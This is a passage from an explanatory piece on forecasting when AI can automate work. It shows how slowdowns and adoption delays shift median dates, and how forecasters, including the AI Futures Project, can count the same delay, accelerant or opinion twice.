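A forecaster can start with a date of this kind and add the other delays one at a time. In this invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that governments or developers delay AI by two years, and companies take a year to put a new capability into wide use:

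| Chance by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work, with no deliberate slowdown | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| AI can do the work, allowing for a slowdown | 18% | 35% | 60% | 78% |
| Companies widely use AI for the work | 0% | 18% | 35% | 60% |

The median is the end of 2028 in the first row, 2029 in the second and 2030 in the third. Three people with the same view of the future could each quote a different one of these dates and seem to disagree. Someone who graded the first forecast by how many companies used AI would also wrongly conclude that it had been too early.

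The delays may not be independent. Governments are probably more likely to intervene if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a slowdown if AI would otherwise arrive by the end of 2028, and a 10 percent chance if it would arrive later. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30 percent, but the chance that AI can do the work by the end of 2028 falls from 35 percent to 25 percent.

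Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, as ERDA's fusion dates were. If governments slow AI development, nobody will know when advanced AI would have arrived otherwise.

### Correcting for the same thing twice

These methods overlap, so a forecaster who uses several of them may count the same delay more than once. Suppose someone uses a pace ratio of 0.65 to move a milestone from 24 months to 37, then multiplies by the thesis writers' 1.64 to correct for the planning fallacy, which gives about 61 months. If the scenario's forecasts were too optimistic, that optimism is part of the reason the ratio is below 1, so most of the second correction repeats the first.

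Forecasters can also count an accelerant twice. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes 22 months to go from a time horizon of 27 hours to one of 2,000 hours. If a forecaster then divides by 1.7 because AI is speeding up research, the wait falls to 13 months. But the recent doubling time already includes whatever help AI was giving, so only a further increase in that help would justify an earlier date.

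The AI Futures Project found an error of this kind in its own model. The project had assumed that recent progress was about as fast as it would have been without AI's help. As a result, the model overstated the effect of each increase in effective compute, and then added AI's contribution on top. The project corrected the error in August because it would have made the forecast dates too early.

A forecaster can avoid correcting twice for the same effect by checking whether the original estimate already includes it. In the August update, Halstead worried that AI systems' poor reasoning and unreliable behavior might delay the Automated Coder, but noted that these faults had already been limiting how much AI sped up programmers' work. The trend in that speedup should therefore already reflect them, and a further delay would make sense only if the faults became a bigger obstacle as other abilities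 improved. A separate correction was easier to justify for Lifland's concern about a shortage of training data, because the model assumed that progress on data would keep up with progress on algorithms.

Forecasters can also count the same opinion twice. Because Kokotajlo's August forecast partly deferred to Lifland's view, averaging their forecasts gives that view extra weight. Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because time horizons, revenue and programmers' speedup all gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the assumptions for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the results of a simple version of the speedup method before choosing some of its inputs.
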